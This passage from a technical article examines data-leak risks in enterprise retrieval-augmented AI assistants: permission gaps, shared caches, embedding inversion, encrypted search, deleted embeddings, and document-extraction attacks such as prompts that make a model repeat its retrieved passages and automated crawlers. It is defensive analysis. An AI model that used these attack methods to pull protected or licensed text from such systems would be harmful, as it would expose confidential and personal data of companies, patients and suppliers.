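If the application checks permissions only in the vector search, it can still reach forbidden text by following the links. At the manufacturer, a permitted customer newsletter might mention the northern sales office. The restructuring plan also mentions that office, so the application can get from the newsletter to the office and then to the plan.

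Thornton (2026), in *Retrieval Pivot Attacks in Hybrid RAG*, measured how often this happens with ordinary questions and no attacker. The vector search alone leaked nothing in any of the three collections. Adding the graph gave these results:

| Collection | Names shared across boundaries | Queries that retrieved forbidden items | Forbidden items per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 invented documents from four organisations | 40 | 95% | 16.0 of 110 |
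| 50,000 emails from the energy company Enron | 19 | 70% | 7.1 of 45 |
| 887 sections of companies' annual reports | 13 | 9% | 0.4 of 39 |

All the leaks took two steps. The leak rate rose with the number of shared names, although three collections are too few to establish a pattern. The annual reports are public, and Thornton made some of them "forbidden" by treating each industry as a separate tenant. The experiment shows how easily the links cross a boundary, but a company's leak rate will depend on how it divides its documents.

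Thornton then checked permissions again on everything the graph search returned. This removed every leak in all three collections and added less than a millisecond. It also removed useful material, because the names in the graph belonged to no tenant and the check rejected all of them. In the invented collection, the number of permitted items per query fell from 94 to 56. Thornton suggests recording which tenants' documents mention each name, letting the search pass through names that the user's own tenant mentions, and checking the passages at the end. Nobody has yet tested how well that would work in these collections.

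Forbidden documents can also affect results without appearing in them. *Entity-Collision* (2026) describes this fault in a memory system for AI agents. The system's reranker raised the score of documents that shared names with many other candidates, but it counted those names before the permission filter removed other users' private documents. One person's files could therefore change the order of another person's search results. In a test, 15 private documents reached the reranker, though the order happened to stay the same. The developers now remove forbidden documents before reranking.

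### Wrong labels and missing project names

Even a check at every step relies on correct labels. But Thornton randomly changed the sensitivity labels on up to 5% of the items in the graph and still found no leaks. Liu and colleagues cite Thornton's paper as showing that corrupted labels bring leaks back, but its February 2026 text reports no such leaks.

The test may have missed leaks caused by false labels. Thornton's check compared the tenant as well as the sensitivity label, and the test altered labels but left the tenant unchanged. A confidential document from the user's own tenant with a false "Public" label should therefore pass. A leak rate of exactly zero suggests that the test judged leaks by the altered labels, in which case it couldn't have detected this error. The sales employee and the board work for the same company, so a false label on the plan could expose it if access depended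 on the label.

Software that assigns labels often relies on clues such as project names, which confidential text doesn't always contain. In *Secure Multifaceted-RAG for Enterprise*, Byun, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied a related problem. They trained a small language model to recognise confidential questions from car engineers, so that the application wouldn't send them to an outside model. The small model caught 100 of 101 confidential questions that named a project. Their figures imply that it caught only 42 of the 90 that didn't, such as a question about why a door bracket had to move.

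A larger model would probably do better, but there may be a limit to what any reader can tell from the text. A human expert caught 146 of the 191 confidential questions, only four more than the small model, and raised more false alarms. Companies should therefore use the context they know to set labels. If every new file in the project team's folder is labelled "Confidential" by default, the label doesn't depend on whether the author mentions the project.

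### Answers stored for another user

Some applications store answers in a cache and reuse them to save time and money. A semantic cache compares embeddings to find similar questions, so it can reuse an answer even when the wording differs. Because the application returns the stored answer without searching, it doesn't check permissions, and the sales employee could receive an answer generated for a director.

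A separate cache for each user prevents this, but it would rarely help because few people ask the same question twice. The manufacturer could instead store each answer with a list of all the chunks in its context, and reuse it only for someone who may currently read every one of them. The same rule applies to an adapter trained on restricted documents. The list has to include chunks that the answer doesn't cite, because they may have influenced it.

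Programming errors can also send cached data to the wrong person. On March 20, 2023, OpenAI took ChatGPT offline after some users saw the titles of other people's conversations. The cause was a fault in the open-source software that connected ChatGPT to its cache. If someone cancelled a request at the wrong moment, the reply could remain on a shared connection and go to the next user. OpenAI said the fault might also have exposed payment information of 1.2% of the paying subscribers active during a nine-hour period. The company added a check that cached data belongs to the user who requested it.

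### Three harmless documents that reveal the plan

All the failures so far involve a document that somebody shouldn't have received. The sales employee could also learn about the closure from documents that everyone may read and whose labels are correct:

- The facilities calendar shows that the lease on the northern sales office ends on March 31 and that the company won't renew it.
- An IT schedule lists every computer in that office for return to the supplier in the same week.
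- A customer-service notice transfers all northern customers permanently to the southern office from April 1.

Any two of these facts have an innocent explanation. If the lease ends and the computers go back, for instance, the office may be moving to a new building with new equipment. All three together make a closure much more likely. An assistant that retrieves all three to answer the question about the northern region can state that conclusion without opening the restructuring plan.

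A rule that decides each person's access one document at a time can prevent this only by forbidding a document that is harmless by itself. To let the employee read any two of the three documents, the rule has to allow each one, which lets the employee read all three.

A more complicated rule could depend on what the employee has already read. Banks and consultancies use such rules to keep competing clients' files separate, but they know in advance which clients compete. The manufacturer would first have to find the dangerous combinations, and 100,000 passages form about 167 trillion groups of three. Even then, the employee might have heard about the lease from a colleague, which no system would record.

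Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?*, tested whether assistants combine facts in this way without being asked. They built 288 cases in which a user's earlier conversations reveal a sensitive fact only when combined. For example, one conversation might contain the date of an appointment, another a booking code, and a third the fact that the code stands for a counselling programme at a particular clinic. They then gave the assistant an ordinary task that didn't require the secret and told it not to volunteer private facts.

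A case counted as a disclosure if at least two of three answers linked the user to the service, the place and the date. Disclosures occurred in 5.9–13.9% of cases with six different memory systems, in 22.9% when the assistant could see the complete conversations, and in none when it had no history. The experiment used a small model and one person's memories, so the rates don't carry over directly to a company's document collection. They could well be higher for the sales employee, whose question is about the changes the plan would bring.

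Yang and colleagues also removed some of the clues that connected the conversations, such as shared identifiers. This could stop the assistant from stating the full fact even though the service, place and date were still visible. A filter that searches for sensitive words would give the same result with or without those clues.

Xu and colleagues found that only two of 56 papers on defences aimed to protect information across many questions. One describes a method that tracks personal information over a series of questions to limit what someone can piece together. Before announcing the closure, the project team can run a simpler check by signing in to a test account with an ordinary employee's permissions and asking the assistant about the northern office. If the answer points to a closure, the team can restrict one of the three documents until the announcement.

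### Access reviews and retrieval logs

In an access review, the owner of a document or site checks who can open it and removes people and groups that no longer need access. If the manufacturer's passages come from 10,000 documents and each takes five minutes to review, the whole job takes about 833 hours. It makes more sense to start with sites that the whole company can open and search them for subjects such as salaries and redundancies.

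Logs of what the assistant retrieves can show which permissions to review, such as those on HR documents that it often gives to people outside HR. Each log entry should record who asked, when, which chunks the search returned and which permission allowed each one. A record of opened files isn't enough, because an employee who gets a good summary may never open the original. Where possible, the log should store document identifiers instead of text, since many administrators may be able to read it, and the identifiers shouldn't be file names, because even one like the name in the video would reveal too much.

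Audit logs can miss files that an assistant has read. In August 2025 Zack Korman, chief technology officer of the security company Pistachio, reported that Microsoft 365 Copilot could summarise a file without logging that it had accessed it, if the answer didn't include a link to the file. An employee about to leave for a competitor could have gone through confidential files this way without the log showing it. Microsoft fixed the fault that month but, according to Korman, decided not to notify customers, so companies that rely on logs from before the fix may not know that entries are missing. To find such gaps, a company can ask the assistant about a test file in several ways and check that each request appears in the log.

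## Protecting the vector database

Permission filters and retrieval logs don't stop someone who copies the vector database. An administrator, the hosting provider or a thief with a stolen backup can read its files without sending a query. The manufacturer can encrypt its text chunks and keep the keys elsewhere, but the embeddings usually stay readable because an ordinary search has to compare each question with them.

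*Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2023) showed that embeddings can be turned back into text and recommended treating them with the same care as the raw text. Companies sometimes store embeddings in the belief that this is impossible, because an embedding looks like a meaningless list of numbers.

### How embedding inversion works

Suppose an attacker has stolen an embedding $d$ and can send any text $x$ to the embedding model $\phi$ that produced it. The attacker wants the text whose embedding comes closest to the stolen one:

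$$\hat{x}=\arg\max_x \cos(\phi(x),d).$$

Trying every text is hopeless. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about $10^{144}$ possible passages of 32 tokens. Morris and colleagues' method, Vec2Text, starts with a guess and corrects it:

1. A language model trained on pairs of texts and embeddings writes a first guess from $d$.
2. The attacker embeds the guess with the same embedding model.
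3. A second model, the corrector, receives the stolen embedding, the guess, the guess's embedding and the difference between the two embeddings. It writes a better guess.
4. The attacker repeats steps 2 and 3 until the guess stops getting closer.

For a line in the restructuring plan, the first guess might be that the company will move its southern office in May. The corrector uses the difference between the guess's embedding and the original's to change "southern" to "northern" and "move" to "close". The attacker can tell the guess is right when the cosine similarity between the two embeddings is 1, because two different texts almost never have the same embedding.

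Earlier attacks tried to reconstruct the text from its embedding in one step. *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (2025) describes one such attack, which converts the embedding into a prompt for a language model. In tests by Morris and colleagues on 32-token Wikipedia passages, two earlier methods recovered about half the words but never a whole passage. Vec2Text's first guess also never matched a whole passage. After 50 rounds of correction, it matched 40.6% of the passages, and 92% when the attacker kept several candidate guesses in each round.

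### Text length and subject matter

Recovery gets much harder as the text gets longer. These are Morris and colleagues' best results:

| Text | Embedding model | Length | Recovered exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia passages | GTR-base (open) | 32 tokens | 92% |
| Web passages | OpenAI's ada-002 | About 32 tokens | 61% |
| Web passages | OpenAI's ada-002 | About 81 tokens | 8% |
| Clinical notes | GTR-base (open) | 32 tokens | 26% |

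Vec2Text can reveal much of a text even when it doesn't reconstruct it exactly. At 81 tokens, its guesses scored 84 out of 100 for word overlap with the original. It also recovered 89% of full names in the clinical notes. These were fake names that other researchers had inserted in place of the removed patient names. Word overlap fell to between 52 and 65 for unfamiliar texts of about 128 tokens.

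OpenAI's document-search service uses chunks of 800 tokens by default, more than six times as long as the longest of these, so an attacker is unlikely to recover a page of the restructuring plan word for word. But a company's database also holds embeddings of short texts, such as chat messages and calendar entries. A semantic cache stores embeddings of users' questions, and a director's question about when to tell staff that the northern office is closing might be only a dozen words long.

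Newer commercial embedding models are also vulnerable. Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, trained Vec2Text to attack OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small. Training took about two and a half days on five workstation graphics cards. In tests on texts of 60–80 characters, Vec2Text recovered 24.5% of general instructions and 47.4% of health instructions exactly, ignoring capitalization. The rates for a Mistral model were 18.5% and 31.6%. The tests allowed only five rounds of correction with one candidate per round, so an attacker who used more of either would probably recover more.

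The health instructions came from a general collection and often began with the same phrases, such as "What are the symptoms of", which may have made them easier to guess. Short pieces of program code were the hardest to recover.

The standard attack can fail on real medical records. In *Ghost Vectors*, Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues (2026) tried an unmodified version of Vec2Text on 100 intensive-care records. The recovered text scored at most 0.009 on ROUGE-L, which compares the order of words in two texts on a scale from 0 to 1. Text length may explain part of the contrast with the results of Morris and colleagues, who cut their notes to 32 tokens. After Chakraborttii and colleagues trained the attack on medical text and let it consider several candidates, the score rose to 0.232 on the records they had held back for testing. Specialised language therefore protects a company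 only until an attacker finds similar text to train on, which wouldn't be difficult for the manufacturer's contracts and product sheets.

### Attacks that need less knowledge of the embedding model

Vec2Text needs fresh training for each embedding model, and it has to query that model during the attack. Several newer methods relax these requirements.

*Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) describes two of them. In ALGEN, from 2025, the attacker trains a text generator on public data with a local embedding model, then learns to convert stolen embeddings into that model's format. If $d_i$ and $a_i$ are the victim's and the attacker's embeddings of the same text, the conversion is a matrix $W$ chosen to make

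$$\sum_i \lVert W d_i-a_i\rVert^2$$

small. A few examples are enough, because the attacker has to learn only the conversion and not how to write text. Zero2Text, from 2026, needs no leaked examples. A language model proposes sentences, the attacker embeds them with both models, and each result improves the conversion between the two formats.

*Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (2025) trains a corrector on the output of the attacker's own embedding model, then uses it without retraining against other embedding models, including ones released later.

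All the reconstruction attacks compared in *Embedding Inference Attack* need either access to the victim's embedding model or some texts paired with their embeddings. The vec2vec method, which Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, needs neither. It relies on different models placing texts in similar patterns. For example, two contracts will be close together in either model, and a contract and a lunch menu will be far apart. Vec2vec learns to translate one model's embeddings into another's by making the translated ones look like a typical collection from the second model, while keeping the distances between them. It also checks that translating an embedding there and back returns the original.

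To test the translations, Jha and colleagues looked for the correct match among 8,192 embeddings. On general text, the closest embedding was correct 82–100% of the time, depending on the pair of models. On patient records, the range was 1–100%, and the perfect scores came from two models whose embeddings were already similar. The translated embeddings revealed information such as the topic of an email, but far less than the full text. Training normally used a million embeddings from each model, ten times as many as the manufacturer has. Hiding the name of the embedding model makes an attack harder, but a company shouldn't rely on it.

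### Added noise and misleadingly low scores

A simple defence adds a small random number to every number in an embedding. Morris and colleagues found a noise level that reduced search quality by only 2% but cut Vec2Text's score to 13% of its original value. They called this a defence against naive attacks. *Denoising-Aware Inversion* (2026) trains a separate network to remove the noise before reconstructing the text, so a test with the standard attack is now a poor measure of how well noise protects an embedding.

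Recovery scores can also mislead because any two English texts share some words, so even unrelated text can score above zero. In Chakraborttii and colleagues' tests on Wikipedia articles, unprotected embeddings gave a ROUGE-L score of 0.207. Strong noise reduced this to 0.073, and vastly more noise brought it no lower. The researchers concluded that noise suppresses recovery without eliminating it. But at that point the embedding had almost nothing in common with the original (a cosine of 0.001 or less), so 0.073 is more likely the score for fluent text unrelated to the article.

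*Provably Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) supports this explanation. In its experiments, a language model given encrypted embeddings to decode wrote grammatical text unrelated to the original. The model did the same when given random numbers.

The attack's score on unprotected embeddings matters just as much. On the intensive-care records, the standard attack scored at most 0.009 with no defence. Liu and colleagues point out that any defence tested there would appear to work, even one that did nothing. A fair test would use the attack trained on medical text, which scored 0.232 on unprotected records.

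Averages can also hide serious leaks. On 1,000 invented patient records, the attack's ROUGE-L score was only 0.085, but it recovered 49.9% of surnames. To check for lucky guesses, Chakraborttii and colleagues gave the attack 200 random vectors. It often produced names, but none matched a patient's surname in the test data. A company testing a defence should therefore count recovered names and amounts as well as overlapping words.

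### Encryption that preserves distances

Normal encryption makes embeddings impossible to search without the key. Some schemes instead hide the numbers but preserve the distances that a search needs. The simplest applies the same secret rotation to every stored embedding and every query embedding. This keeps the angles between them unchanged, so the search returns the same results.

Chakraborttii and colleagues tested a defence that uses a key to rotate embeddings. On 500 Wikipedia embeddings, the rotation reduced the attack's score from 0.207 to 0.073, the level of unrelated text. Reversing the rotation with the key raised the score to 0.215. The server needs this key to process questions, so a thief who can read both the database and the server's settings can reverse the rotation too.

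Ye, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Privacy-Preserving Retrieval Augmented Generation with Distance-Preserving Encryption*, combine a secret scale with noise. A stored embedding $d$ and a question's embedding $q$ become

$$d'=sd+n_d,\qquad q'=sq+n_q,$$

where $s$ is the secret scale and the noise has limited length:

$$\lVert n_d\rVert<\tfrac{3}{8}s\beta,\qquad \lVert n_q\rVert<\tfrac{1}{8}s\beta.$$

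Together, the two kinds of noise change the distance between a question and a chunk by less than $s\beta/2$. If one chunk is closer to the question than another by more than $\beta$, the gap after scaling is more than $s\beta$, so the noise can't reverse their order.

Ye and colleagues used $s=3$ and $\beta=0.2$. Suppose two chunks are at distances 0.9 and 1.2 from the question. Scaling makes these 2.7 and 3.6, and the noise changes each by less than 0.3, so the first stays below 3.0, the second stays above 3.3, and their order is preserved. If the chunks were at distances 0.9 and 1.0, the noise could reverse their order.

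The encryption added only 15 milliseconds to the 80 needed to embed a batch of 128 questions. It lowered Vec2Text's BLEU score, which measures matching word sequences on a scale of 0 to 100, from 83.0 to 12.4. Overlap in individual words fell less, from 0.948 to 0.487. Some of the remaining overlap is probably common words such as "the", but the test doesn't show how many names or amounts survived.

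A stronger reason for doubt is that the noise is small. Embeddings usually have length 1, so scaling gives them length 3, and the noise is at most 0.225, or 7.5% of that. An attacker who shrinks the vector back to length 1 recovers the original direction to within about four degrees. Ye and colleagues tested only the standard Vec2Text and don't say whether they undid the scaling first. If they didn't, some of the fall in BLEU may have occurred because Vec2Text received vectors that were three times too long. An attack trained to remove noise would be a much better test.

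The scheme can also hide what a user is looking for by adding noise to the question and fetching extra results for the user's computer to sort. With 100,000 embeddings of 768 numbers each, getting the ten right chunks required fetching 108 with light noise and 571 with heavier noise. With 1,536 numbers per embedding, those counts rose to 245 and 1,492.

### Fully encrypted search and what its paths reveal

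Homomorphic encryption gives stronger protection. It lets a server add and multiply encrypted numbers without decrypting them, which is enough to calculate how similar a question is to a chunk. Ranking the chunks is harder because the server can't see which of two encrypted scores is larger.

Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *PRAG*, solve this in two ways. In the first version, the server replaces comparisons with formulas that need only addition and multiplication. In the second, it sends encrypted scores to the user's computer, which decrypts them and tells the server where to search next. On 100,000 items, the two versions performed as follows:

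| | Server works alone | User's computer helps |
|---|---|---|
| Search time | 1.29 seconds | 7.91 seconds |
| Share of correct results found | 72.5% | 74.5% |
| Data sent per question | 4.1 MB | 78.5 MB |

People who already wait several seconds for an answer might accept an extra 1.3 seconds, whereas other encrypted systems took between 166 seconds and more than an hour. Missing over a quarter of the correct results is a bigger drawback for the manufacturer than the delay. The design also assumes a single client with one key, so the company would still need ordinary permission filters to separate the directors' access from the sales staff's. A cloud-hosted language model would still receive the retrieved chunks.

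Even when everything is encrypted, the host can see which items the server visits. Because the HNSW index links similar embeddings, a host that records many searches can work out which encrypted chunks are close in meaning and which ones people look for most. If it knows what one chunk contains, it can guess the subject of that chunk's neighbours.

Li and colleagues tested two defences against a simulated host that watched 10,000 searches. One adds fake searches, and the other regularly re-encrypts and regroups the data, so the host has to start again.

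| Defence | Links the host recovered | False links among its guesses | Search time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.7% | 8.2% | Unchanged |
| Fake searches | 6.8% | 48.7% | 28% longer |
| New encryption every 1,000 searches | 5.1% | 41.7% | Unchanged |
| Both | 1.1% | 83.5% | 28% longer |

Liu and colleagues give 18.3% as the starting share of links the host recovers, but that result already includes some fake searches. Without any defence, the host recovers about a third of the links.

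The search times don't include re-encrypting the data. If the manufacturer's staff ask 20,000 questions a day, the company would have to re-encrypt the data 20 times a day. Building the faster version's encrypted index took 398 seconds, so if each re-encryption took as long, the total would be about 2.2 hours of computing a day.

Li and colleagues also derive a limit on how well the host can reconstruct the network:

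$$\frac{Q}{(1+\rho)N},$$

apart from a negligible term, where $Q$ is the number of searches between renewals, $\rho$ the rate of fake searches and $N$ the number of items. For 10,000 searches of 100,000 items without fake searches, this gives 10%. The simulated host recovered 34.7% of the links, so the formula can't be a limit on the share of links recovered. The simulation is the safer guide.

### Permissions built into embeddings

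Some researchers have tried to build access rules into the embeddings, so that the search favours permitted chunks without a separate filter. A trusted server gives each access policy, such as "board" or "all staff", its own secret transformation. It transforms every chunk according to the chunk's policy, and every question according to a policy the user belongs to.

Nouyep and colleagues analyse a general form of these schemes. For policy $p$, the server rotates the embedding $d$ with a secret rotation $R_p$ and attaches an extra block of numbers, the anchor $a_p$, multiplied by a size $M$:

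$$u_p(d)=\begin{pmatrix}R_p d\\ M a_p\end{pmatrix}.$$

Embeddings and anchors have length 1, and the anchors of different policies are at right angles, so their product is zero. Because a rotation doesn't change lengths, every transformed vector has squared length $1+M^2$. If the question and the chunk have the same policy, the rotations cancel out and the anchors contribute $M^2$:

$$\text{sim}_{\text{same}}=\frac{q\cdot d+M^2}{1+M^2}.$$

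If the chunk belongs to another policy $p'$, the anchors contribute nothing:

$$\text{sim}_{\text{other}}=\frac{(R_p q)\cdot(R_{p'}d)}{1+M^2}.$$

The product of two vectors of length 1 lies between −1 and 1. The lowest possible similarity within a policy is therefore $(M^2-1)/(1+M^2)$, and the highest between policies is $1/(1+M^2)$. Every permitted chunk ranks above every forbidden one if

$$M^2-1>1,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad M^2>2.$$

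With $M^2=3$, the lowest similarity within a policy is $2/4=0.5$ and the highest between policies is $1/4=0.25$. So when the sales employee asks about the northern region, even an irrelevant canteen menu for all staff scores at least 0.5, while the restructuring plan scores at most 0.25.

This guarantees the order of the results but doesn't remove any. If the employee may read only six chunks and the search returns ten, the last four will be forbidden. The server can prevent this by rejecting every result below a cutoff, such as 0.4 when $M^2=3$. $M$ also shouldn't be too large, because differences in relevance shrink as it grows. When Nouyep and colleagues used a value of a billion with cosine similarity, the scores became indistinguishable and the search found only 2% of the right results.

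With suitable settings, the three published schemes Nouyep and colleagues tested returned no forbidden chunks and found as many of the right ones as a pre-filter. The schemes were much worse at hiding the embeddings. An attacker who has both the original and transformed versions of some embeddings can use a standard calculation to estimate the transformation and reverse it for the rest. This took only 200–400 pairs. The attack counted as successful when searches with the recovered embeddings returned at least 80% of the same top ten results. Nouyep and colleagues didn't try to reconstruct text, but an attacker could next apply an inversion attack to the recovered embeddings.

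A few hundred pairs are enough because embeddings don't use all their dimensions equally. In a model with 1,024 dimensions, 291 directions accounted for 90% of the variation. The same calculation also needed 300 pairs when the embeddings had no protection, so the protection schemes add little or nothing to the number of pairs needed.

However, the attacker needs unusually good access. To recover the board's embeddings, a sales employee would need the original text of a few hundred board passages and the matching transformed embeddings. Nouyep and colleagues assume that the hosting provider helps the employee get these pairs. A former member of the project team who kept old files might be a more realistic attacker, but would still need a copy of the database.

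An attacker who has enough pairs and can send questions directly to the database can also forge a question that the database treats as coming from the board. This took 200–1,800 pairs. One scheme used the same rotation for every policy, so an attacker could learn the rotation from documents they were allowed to read and then needed only one pair from the board. The company can block forged questions by having the database accept only those signed by the trusted server.

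The hosting provider can learn who shares access to what without any pairs. A standard clustering program separated the chunks by policy almost perfectly, with agreement of 0.97–1.00 on a scale where 0 means chance. On unprotected embeddings it scored about 0. The provider could notice a small new group growing quickly, as might happen when a project team starts planning a closure. An ordinary permission filter is easier to understand and check, and these schemes don't hide enough to justify replacing it.

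### Deleted embeddings that stay in the index

Removing a restructuring plan from the assistant may not remove its embeddings from the disk. In an HNSW index, searches follow links between embeddings, and taking one out would break some of those paths. Many databases therefore just mark the embedding as deleted and leave it out of the results.

Chakraborttii and colleagues stored 5,000 Wikipedia articles in Chroma, an open-source vector database, and deleted 500. Chroma no longer returned them, but the researchers could still read all 500 embeddings from the index file, practically unchanged. FAISS, a search library from Meta, has no delete function for this type of index. In a third system, Weaviate, the files grew after the deletion, which suggests that the embeddings were still there, but the researchers couldn't read the file format to confirm this.

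Vec2Text recovered 25.5% of the names and 46.4% of the places from deleted entries about 98 living people. Some of these might be lucky guesses about well-known subjects. In a stricter test on 50 deleted records with names or places that appeared nowhere in the remaining data, the attack still recovered some of those names or places from nine records. Storing each number in an embedding in fewer bits doesn't prevent this. Even at one bit per number, the attack kept 59% of its original recovery score, though part of that would be chance overlap. At the measured speed, one graphics card could process a million deleted embeddings in under nine hours.

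If a customer uses their right under EU law to have personal data erased, the company may wrongly tell them the data is gone. Deleted embeddings can also affect other people's search results, because searches still pass through them. In a test with FAISS, 95% of result lists changed after researchers actually removed the deleted items.

Rebuilding the index from the remaining documents removes the leftovers. Chakraborttii and colleagues prefer to encrypt the deleted embeddings and destroy the key. This took 2.5 milliseconds for 500 embeddings, compared with 2.25 seconds for a rebuild, and reduced the recovery score to zero. They report a score of 0.207 after rebuilding, but only because they assumed that the attacker had copied the files beforehand. They acknowledge elsewhere that encrypting embeddings when they are deleted doesn't protect earlier copies either, so the two methods should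 protect the deleted text equally well. Encryption is faster, but it leaves useless entries in the index, and in their test the search then found only 90.4% of the right results.

Backups need a different solution. If the manufacturer encrypts the database files and their backups from the start, with a separate key for each project, it can later destroy the restructuring project's key and make every stored copy of that project's data unreadable. The keys have to be in a separate key service, because a backup that also contained the key could still be decrypted. An ordinary delete command is not enough to destroy a key. Chakraborttii and colleagues warn that SQLite, a widely used small database, leaves deleted keys recoverable in its file, just as the vector index does with deleted embeddings.

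## Extracting documents through permitted questions

Encrypting or deleting stored embeddings doesn't protect text that an assistant reveals in its answers. Suppose the manufacturer opens a chatbot on its website that answers repair questions using 20,000 chunks of service manuals. Suppliers wrote some of these manuals and licensed them on condition that the manufacturer not republish them. Every visitor may ask about every manual, so the permission filter allows every search, even though no visitor may copy the collection. A hospital has the same problem if its doctors may ask what worked for similar patients but may not read those patients' files.

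A competitor who copied the manuals could connect them to any language model and offer the same service. Few researchers have tested defences against an attacker who has permission to use the system. Liu and colleagues surveyed 118 papers on defences, and only 16 considered such an attacker.

### Making the model repeat its documents

A model can copy out the passages in its context if a user asks it to. The attacker's message needs to name a subject, which determines what the search returns, and ask the model to reproduce the results. The attacker works through the collection by changing the subject each time. Early attacks took their subjects from fixed lists and often retrieved the same passages again. Attackers now choose each subject based on the passages they have already extracted.

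*SNAPRAG* (Coşğun, Küpçü and colleagues, 2026) tested an attack of this kind on five collections of 1,000 documents each. The attacker didn't know what the collections contained or which models the applications used.

| Collection | Questions allowed | Documents recovered | Recovered despite a moderation model | Questions needed for half, without moderation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedical texts | 2,000 | 69.7% | 58.0% | 997 |
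| Wikipedia | 2,000 | 68.5% | 50.7% | 942 |
| General passages | 2,000 | 79.3% | 75.3% | 453 |
| Covid-19 research | 1,000 | 92.1% | 91.8% | 219 |
| Scientific papers | 1,000 | 96.9% | 96.3% | 208 |

A document counted as recovered if the stolen version scored above 0.5 on ROUGE-L, so some recovered texts may lack much of the original wording. The applications used small models (3 to 8 billion parameters), and larger commercial models may refuse more of these requests.

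The moderation model checked each question together with the retrieved documents, and then checked the answer. It blocked 40.8% of the attack's questions on the Wikipedia collection but only 1.2% on the scientific papers. Moderation models mainly detect harmful content, and a request to repeat a page about pump seals isn't harmful in that sense.

### Collecting the contents through ordinary questions

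An attacker can also extract documents without making suspicious requests. *Connect the Dots* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes RAGCrawler, a program that sends a chatbot ordinary questions, records the facts in the answers as a graph, and looks for gaps. If the chatbot has explained how to replace the seals on two pumps but not on a third, the program sends a question about the third.

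They measured coverage, the share of the collection that the search had returned for at least one question. If $D_{q_t}$ is the set of documents retrieved for question $t$, then after $T$ questions

$$\text{coverage}=\frac{|D_{q_1}\cup D_{q_2}\cup\dots\cup D_{q_T}|}{|D|}.$$

RAGCrawler averaged 66.8% coverage within 1,000 questions across four collections and four language models, with a maximum of 84.4%. Some applications reword each question before searching, which can remove hidden commands, but RAGCrawler's questions contain none.

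Yao and colleagues also prove that an attacker who always picks the question expected to reveal the most new documents will achieve at least $1-1/e$, or about 63%, of the best possible strategy's expected coverage. An outsider can't calculate the expected number of new documents without seeing the collection, so RAGCrawler estimates it from the growth of its graph. The proof therefore doesn't strictly apply to RAGCrawler.

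Coverage overstates what the attacker gets, because a document counts even if the answer used only one of its sentences. When Coşğun and colleagues ran RAGCrawler on their five collections, it covered 38–84% of the documents but recovered at most 1% of them by the ROUGE-L test. The attacker gets facts in the chatbot's words, which may be little use for republishing a manual but can be enough to run a rival service. Answers from an assistant built from RAGCrawler's results scored up to 0.699 for similarity to the original assistant's answers. This score is hard to judge, because a model without any stolen text would also give some similar answers.

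### Finding out whether a document is in the collection

Membership inference tests whether a collection contains a document that the attacker already has or knows about. If the collection belongs to an addiction clinic, even the presence of someone's record is a secret. Mu and colleagues explain that a system tends to answer more accurately and consistently when the collection contains the document.

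Naseh, Peng and Suri (2025) use this difference in their Interrogation Attack, described in *Riddle Me This! Stealthy Membership Inference for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. A language model writes 30 natural questions that the system should be able to answer only with the document, and the attacker counts the correct answers. Suppose the system gets 60% of such questions right when it has the document and 30% when it doesn't. One answer is then weak evidence, but over 30 questions the expected counts are 18 and 9. An attacker who takes 14 or more correct answers to mean the document is present will be wrong less than 5% of the time, whether or not the document is there.

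The attack found about twice as many of the documents present as earlier methods did, with false alarms held to 1%, and cost less than two cents per document. Simple detectors flagged earlier attacks up to 76 times as often because those attacks relied on unnatural wording.

The attack worked less well on a collection of about 200,000 patient-doctor conversations. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Private-RAG*, ran it with 30 questions per document and got an AUC of about 0.6. AUC is the probability that a document in the collection scores higher than one outside it, so guessing gives 0.5. A model can answer many medical questions from its training or from a similar conversation, which probably narrowed the difference in scores. A newer attack needs far fewer questions, as the title of *Five Queries Are Enough* (2026) indicates.

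Membership inference also has legitimate uses. A supplier could use it to check whether a competitor's chatbot contains its manuals.

### Thresholds and rewritten passages

A relevance threshold keeps a chunk out of the context unless its embedding is close enough to the question's. It works against questions that combine an unrelated subject with a request to copy, since those often aren't close to any chunk. But it also removes chunks that honest users need. In 2024 Zeng and others found that a threshold reduced copying, but the ROUGE-L score of the system's ordinary answers fell by two-thirds, from 0.39 to 0.13.

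Liu and colleagues tested a threshold requiring a cosine similarity of at least 0.5. With the model Qwen3-8B, an attacker who could ask seven questions recovered 32.5% of the hidden facts, down from 42.5% without it. Ordinary users' answers scored 11.5 points lower on a 100-point measure of correct content. The threshold therefore seems to hurt honest users about as much as the attacker.

A company can instead rewrite the passages before the model reads them, by summarising them or replacing names. Other defences act while the model writes. These are some of the 2026 results in Liu and colleagues' survey:

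| Defence | What the researchers measured | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing identifying details in passages | Private details leaked from medical conversations | 0.23 | 0.17 |
| The same | Private details leaked from company email | 0.63 | 0.33 |
| Writing from a draft model that has limited access to the source | Chunks recovered, relative to no defence | 1.00 | 0.51 |
| Going back when a sentence begins to reveal a protected name | Leakage, relative to no defence | 1.00 | 0.13 |
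| Detecting extraction while the system runs | Chunks recovered | 97.4% | 1.6% |

The tests in the table used different data and attackers, so their results can't show which defence is best. Most of the defences left substantial leakage. When names and other details were replaced, the share of relevant documents the search found fell by up to 35%.

Detection has by far the best result, but its measure counts a chunk as recovered only if the attacker gets text close to the original. By a similar measure, RAGCrawler recovers at most 1% of documents even when they are unprotected. The 1.6% therefore does not measure how well detection works against an attacker who collects facts through ordinary questions.

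Rewriting has a related weakness. When Liu and colleagues told models to summarise in their own words, the models copied much less, but attackers recovered about as many facts. A user allowed to ask for a bolt's tightening torque will get the number, however the model phrases the answer.

### Limits on questions

Both ways of collecting a library take hundreds of questions, so a company can limit how many each account may ask. Suppose each answer reveals ten chunks, chosen at random from the manufacturer's 20,000. After $T$ questions, the attacker can expect to have the share

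$$1-\left(1-\frac{10}{20{,}000}\right)^{T}.$$

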